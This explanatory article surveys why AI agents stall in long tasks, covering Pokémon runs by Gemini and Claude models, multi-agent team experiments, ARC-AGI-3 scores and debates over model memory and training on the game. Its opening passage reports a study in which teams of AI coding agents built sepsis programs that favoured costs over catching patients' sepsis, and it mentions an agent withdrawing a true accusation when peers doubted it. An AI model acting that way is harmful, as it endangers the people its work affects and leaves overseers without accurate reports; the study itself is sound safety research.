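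A single agent mostly chose to protect patients, while a team of eight coders and a manager who divided the work among them more often kept costs down. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a model's behavior in one kind of team doesn't reliably predict its behavior in another.

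Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap. The researchers tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review their work, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two newest models, but not consistently elsewhere.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents in a team leave problems to one another. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, discover that it was harming patients, and try to fix it. Averaged over the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher after the researchers controlled for those three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

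The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down what safety required of the whole system and make one coder responsible for it, with authority to change anybody's files. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. On the news task, the teams came within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, where an 8-point gap remained.

This may explain why peers in the Village got Grok out of its loop but didn't correct the belief in the contact list. Anyone reading the chat could see that Grok was repeating itself, but somebody had to open the list to find the problem with it. An agent responsible for the list would have had a reason to open it. The comparison is speculative, since the Village's agents had no manager and the study included no false claims from a teammate.

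Criticism can also make a group perform worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. Similarly, Opus 4.5 withdrew a true accusation because others doubted it.

AI Digest has run a few of the Village's goals with a single agent, and Tekofsky reports that it typically did about as well as the whole group. The agents' help to each other may therefore do little more than offset the trouble they cause. The games week is a partial exception. With a shared chat, some agents copied one that was doing better and scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the week without the chat, the agents stayed with whichever game they had tried first.

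## Have stronger models removed the stalls?

Adding more agents did little to prevent stalls. Switching to a newer model has helped much more, although the scaffold has usually changed at the same time. The cleanest comparison is from late 2025, when Zhang had Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, play Pokémon Crystal with the same scaffold.

### Two Gemini models in Crystal

Karten and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in about half as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro and with about 60% fewer tokens. That works out to about a fifth fewer tokens per step, so most of the saving came from taking fewer steps.

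The gap grew later in the game. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, a second-hand summary of Zhang's account, 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden last opponent in 17 days, using 1.88 billion tokens. By then, 2.5 Pro had four badges. The article gives a projection of 69 days and over 15 billion tokens for 2.5 Pro to do the same, about four times as long and eight times as many tokens. That projection depends on how often 2.5 Pro would have stalled again, which nobody can know.

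Gemini 2.5 Pro's worst recorded stall was in the Olivine Lighthouse, which Gemini 3 Pro cleared by finally stepping into a pit. The 16,403 steps that 2.5 Pro took to win the Fog Badge are only a rough measure of this stall, because the badge comes from a gym in another town and can be won without clearing the lighthouse.

The newer model, 3 Pro, almost certainly had a long stall as well, losing days at the switch puzzle in Goldenrod City. Karten and colleagues don't say which model got stuck there, but the puzzle opens only after the seventh badge, and 2.5 Pro had four when the race ended.

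The prompt may have prolonged this stall, because it told the agent to rely on what it observed in the game instead of its training data. In *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, a discussion thread started by the user alphabetting, a commenter quotes Zhang as saying that he asked the same model about the puzzle several times in a separate chat, and that it gave the correct solution more often than not. Zhang took this as a sign that the prompt had suppressed the model's knowledge. Another possible explanation is that a question in a chat names the puzzle, whereas an agent in the game first has to recognise it.

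Gemini 3 Pro also spent hours in a loop with the in-game radio because it assumed that left and right changed the station, when the correct buttons were up and down. In the eighth gym, the game data didn't show which boulders had already fallen, and the model kept repeating itself until it checked the screenshot. It still acted on untested guesses, but it usually tested them within hours or days.

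Each model could write its own tools during play, so the two scaffolds were identical only at the start. The comparison is still valid, since writing good tools is part of what a stronger model does better. The bigger limitation is that each model played only once.

### Claude from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7

No two Claude models have raced like this, but eight have played Pokémon Red one after another on the Claude stream, and viewers have described what changed.

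Models improved most at using notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote notes diligently but seldom seemed to act on them. It also showed little sign of remembering anything older than the last few messages, although its context held much more. Opus 4.5 could usually refer to events from the past quarter of an hour, and it could retrace a route it had written down.

Hu cites Anthropic's comparison of two models' notes after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into folders, including a list of lessons from its failures, and had won three badges.

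Opus 4.5 also noticed more often than earlier Claude models that events in its context were repeating, and then tried something different. It could do this only when the repetition fit in its context. A tour of Silph Co.'s eleven floors could be too long for that, which may be why Opus 4.5 escaped small loops quickly but rechecked the same floors for weeks. Opus 4.7 was quicker than Opus 4.5 to drop a failing approach, though one long-time viewer found it a little more stubborn than Opus 4.6.

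Better vision improved the models' grasp of the game's rules. Trainers in Pokémon challenge anyone who walks into their line of sight. Opus 4.5 never worked this out and treated the fights as mostly random, while Opus 4.7 could dodge trainers it saw on the screen. After a close loss to the Champion, Opus 4.7 also stocked up on healing items and used one at the right moment in the last battle.

Some weaknesses remained. One false statement in the notes could still delay Opus 4.5 by days. Opus 4.7 still tested solid objects by walking into them, and it had trouble working out where to push a boulder even after locating the switch.

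The worst stalls moved to later parts of the game, from Mt. Moon to Celadon City, then to Silph Co. and the Cinnabar Mansion, and finally to Victory Road. This alone doesn't mean that the models stalled less, because an agent can't get stuck in a place it never reaches. Comparing models at the same place is more informative. Opus 4.5 crossed Mt. Moon in a small fraction of the steps that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in fewer steps than Opus 4.5 spent in Silph Co. alone.

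### Claude Fable 5 in four games

At least two models released since Opus 4.7's win, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, have finished FireRed. OpenAI reports Sol's win in a passing mention in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Hu's tests of Fable 5 are much shorter than the FireRed runs, but he published the full logs, which show how the model plays games it knows to different degrees.

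| Game | Steps | Furthest point | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireRed | 2,000 | First badge at step 1,785, then Route 3 | $73.50 |
| Sapphire | 2,000 | First badge at about step 1,110, then the second gym leader | $93.87 |
| Team Rocket Edition, fan-made | 2,000 | Middle of the first mission | $113.44 |
| Crystal | 763, with restarts | First road | – |

In Sapphire, Fable 5 again wrote down events before they happened. At step 539, before entering a wood, it noted that it should expect a fight with a villain's henchman and a scene with a researcher. Hu also found a harmless false belief. Throughout the run, the model called the game Ruby, Sapphire's sister version, in its notes. The two versions have different villains, so the model wrote "Aqua/Magma" to cover both and never checked which game it was playing.

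Hu credits the faster first badge to two changes in his scaffold. He let the model organise its notes freely, and he removed the advice to keep button sequences short. Average presses per step rose from 3.3 in FireRed to 4.3 in Sapphire. At those averages, the first badge took roughly 6,000 presses in FireRed and 4,700 in Sapphire, which is about 20% fewer presses, compared with 38% fewer steps. The two games also have different maps, so even the smaller reduction may not reflect better play.

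In 2,000 steps of *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, the fan-made game that Hu chose because the model couldn't have memorised it, Fable 5 covered what Hu estimates would take a person 40 to 60 minutes. In FireRed, it covered two and a half to three hours' worth. It used the word "blocked" 905 times in its reasoning, compared with 264 in FireRed, and recorded seeing the same dialogue again 34 times, compared with six. But it also wrote 80% more text, so it used "blocked" about twice as often per word.

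Only 11% of the frames were repeats, about the same as in FireRed (8%), so most of this wasn't looping. Fable 5 mainly struggled to keep track of places it had seen. At step 456, it described the building in front of it as looking like a Pokémon Center, but walked on because it was searching for a warehouse. At step 1,570, it got an errand involving a chef at the Pokémon Center and wrote this down, but then returned to the base where it had started. Near the end, it was still guessing in its notes that an unexplored staircase might lead to the Pokémon Center.

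Hu treats the difference between the two runs as a rough estimate of how much memorised walkthroughs help. He acknowledges that the games differ in other ways, including a starting maze that is much harder than FireRed's first town. The fan-made game was also partly familiar to the model. The gang's base is a building from FireRed, and the model remembered that the original had password doors.

A lack of walkthroughs is a weaker explanation for the Crystal result, because people have written about that game for decades. Fable 5 worked out that ledges can only be jumped in one direction and tried the gaps between them one by one, but it never got across Route 29. Hu suggests that it remembers Crystal in less detail than FireRed. That may be true, but the test was also poor. Its 763 steps included three restarts from the beginning, and the notes carried over each time, so the model could read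 about progress that the restart had erased. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 have both finished Crystal, although with more help from their scaffolds.

### Puzzles that nobody has explained

ARC-AGI-3's small games are a better test of unfamiliar settings because the agent gets no instructions or stated goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the test requires: exploring, building a model to predict what will happen, working out the goal, and carrying out a plan. A stuck Pokémon agent usually lacks at least one of these.

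When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people with no instructions could solve all 135 games, but every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. To score each level, the test divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the agent needed, then squares the result. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%, so a loop sharply lowers the score even if the agent eventually escapes.

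ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, the model that finished Pokémon Red. The harsh scoring formula can't explain all of that low score. The organisers planned to cut agents off at five times the human action count, so any solved level would score at least 4%. If they applied that limit, Opus 4.7 solved levels making up less than 5% of the total weight, which means it failed almost all of a set of short, unfamiliar games despite having finished a long, famous one.

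Scores rose quickly over the following months. The Decoder reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, around 20% for models of Fable 5's class and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The same models could do far better with a different scaffold. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by keeping the model's reasoning from earlier steps and condensing the history when it got long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

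Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further with a scaffold that has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. If the program predicts that a move will work and it doesn't, the model has to revise the program. With this check, Gemini could hardly have gone on believing through 842 presses that its menu tool was running. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the scaffold scored 98.98% on the public games. That score is somewhat inflated, because they reran the low-scoring games on a stronger model and kept the better result.

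An earlier scaffold didn't carry over to new games. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold was tailored to and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The scaffold by Zeng and colleagues is more general because the model writes the rules for each game itself. Ashok and colleagues report a best score since then of 99.9%, so the most capable models no longer have much trouble with short, unfamiliar games. A long, unfamiliar game like the Team Rocket one relies more on memory, because something the agent sees in the first hour may not matter until the fifth.

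### The comparison with amnesia

One viewer of the Opus 4.5 run compared Claude to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories and depends on written notes. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed during a run, so whatever it learns from playing has to fit into its context or notes. The weights already contain much of what the agent needs for a famous game, but in an unfamiliar one it has to rely on its notes, which are incomplete and sometimes false. The viewer expected future Claude models to have the same limitation unless developers find a better kind of memory.

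Opus 4.7 finished Red with notes, summaries and saved screenshots, and without any new kind of memory. Its improvements over Opus 4.6 were small, but together they were enough. This counts against the argument but doesn't refute every version of it. One reader who liked the comparison thought that models could do anything a person can if they had unlimited time, and that poor memory mainly makes them less useful. On that view, a win after months of play is unsurprising, and only fast wins would be evidence against it. GPT-5.1's 108 hours in Crystal are closer to such evidence, since a human player needs about a third of that time.

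Stronger models also get more out of the same kind of memory. Anthropic had Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 play the card game Slay the Spire with and without files for their notes. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Karten and colleagues similarly found that scaffolds that edit themselves helped only the more capable models. OpenAI's result also supports the reply, because some of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent inability to learn a new game was due to a set-up that threw away its earlier reasoning.

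Hu's fan-made game provides the best evidence for the other side. Fable 5 updated its notes 66 times there and 68 times in FireRed, so it hadn't become careless. It lost track of the Pokémon Center because it had no reason to think the building would matter when it walked past. A person might have remembered the building without deciding to, but an agent that relies on notes has to choose what to write down before it knows what will be useful. Prior knowledge of a game helps with that choice as well as with finding the way, so a win in a famous game reveals little about an agent's memory.

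Better note-taking may solve part of this problem. Near the end of the run, Fable 5 began drawing a map in its notes, using its own notation to show where exits and floor pads led. Hu doubts that text can describe the layout of a whole island. Saved screenshots, which Opus 4.7 could use, would have preserved a picture of the Pokémon Center only if the model had chosen to save one.

The alternative is to change the weights during play, which Karten and colleagues tried in Pokémon Red with a Gemma model. In each round, Gemma played 256 steps, another model scored them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the weakest parts. Gemma then trained on the corrections and continued from the same place in the game. Gemma never got past its starting milestone without this training, but the five trained runs that the paper plots all advanced, some from the beginning of the game and others from a later point.

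This experiment doesn't settle the argument about memory. Gemma learned from a much stronger model's corrections, so its progress may have come from Gemini's knowledge rather than its own experience. The chart also includes only runs that advanced, and the paper doesn't report how many did not.

### Did the companies train their models on Pokémon?

If a developer had trained a model specifically to play Pokémon, its progress in the game would be weak evidence about stalls elsewhere. Commenters in the thread about the Crystal race suspected Google of doing this, since its chief executive had publicised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success. One suggested that Gemini 3 Pro might have read accounts of where its predecessor got stuck.

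Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour in the Olivine Lighthouse doesn't look like recall. A model that had learned the answer would probably have stepped into a pit early, but Gemini did so only after everything else had failed. But the model had been instructed in its prompt to distrust its memory, and one commenter thought it might be acting as though it didn't know the game.

A similar instruction had little visible effect on Fable 5 in FireRed. The model was playing a Chinese translation but wrote the English name "Viridian" 304 times. A literal translation of the Chinese name wouldn't have produced that word, so the model must have connected the two names in training.

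Hu was struck by how precisely Fable 5 remembered FireRed. When he had a small Qwen model play the game, it misremembered the three starting Pokémon as a mixture from other games in the series. But Fable 5 is far larger, and larger models tend to remember more, so its precision isn't evidence of special training. Hu proposes giving several companies' models the same quiz about obscure details of FireRed. If they all did equally well, their knowledge would most likely have come from the public writing they all learned from.

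Viewers of the Claude stream mostly doubt that Anthropic trained on the game. They argue that the company would have started sooner, and that the models would have improved suddenly rather than in small steps. They may be right, but Anthropic could have started at any time, and a little training with each release could also produce small gains. Any training Fable 5 had didn't carry over well to the fan-made game.

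### How the forecasts fared

In March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wandering Mt. Moon, one commenter predicted that a model would finish Pokémon Red within three months. Gemini roughly met that forecast by finishing the nearly identical Blue in May, but its scaffold gave it much more help. Claude, the agent people were discussing, did not finish until May 2026, almost a year later than predicted.

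Another, more careful commenter that month expected one of the labs to succeed eventually, with a scaffold built for this game and a model whose training data included the debate about how to beat it. They also expected people to read too much into the result. Gemini's first win fits this fairly well, except that an independent developer built the scaffold. A third commenter thought models were one improvement away from being able to set and revise their own goals, and that researchers might manage this within a year. Claude did get better at abandoning failed plans, but over several releases and without a single identifiable breakthrough.

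In 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus also expected Claude to finish much sooner than it did. From February 2026 they mostly expected a win in May or June, and Claude won in May. This forecast was easier because a Claude model had already reached Victory Road, and the main uncertainty was when a successor would get through it.

In December 2025, a follower of the streams hoped that models would soon be fast enough for someone to run them all through a whole game on the same scaffold. Models got faster, but the main comparisons published in 2026 stopped at the first or third gym.

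Unfamiliar puzzles held models back for less time than Pokémon did. Claude took 15 months from its first public stream to finish Pokémon Red, whereas the best score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% within 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* recalls how hard the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, had seemed a year and a half before GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on it.
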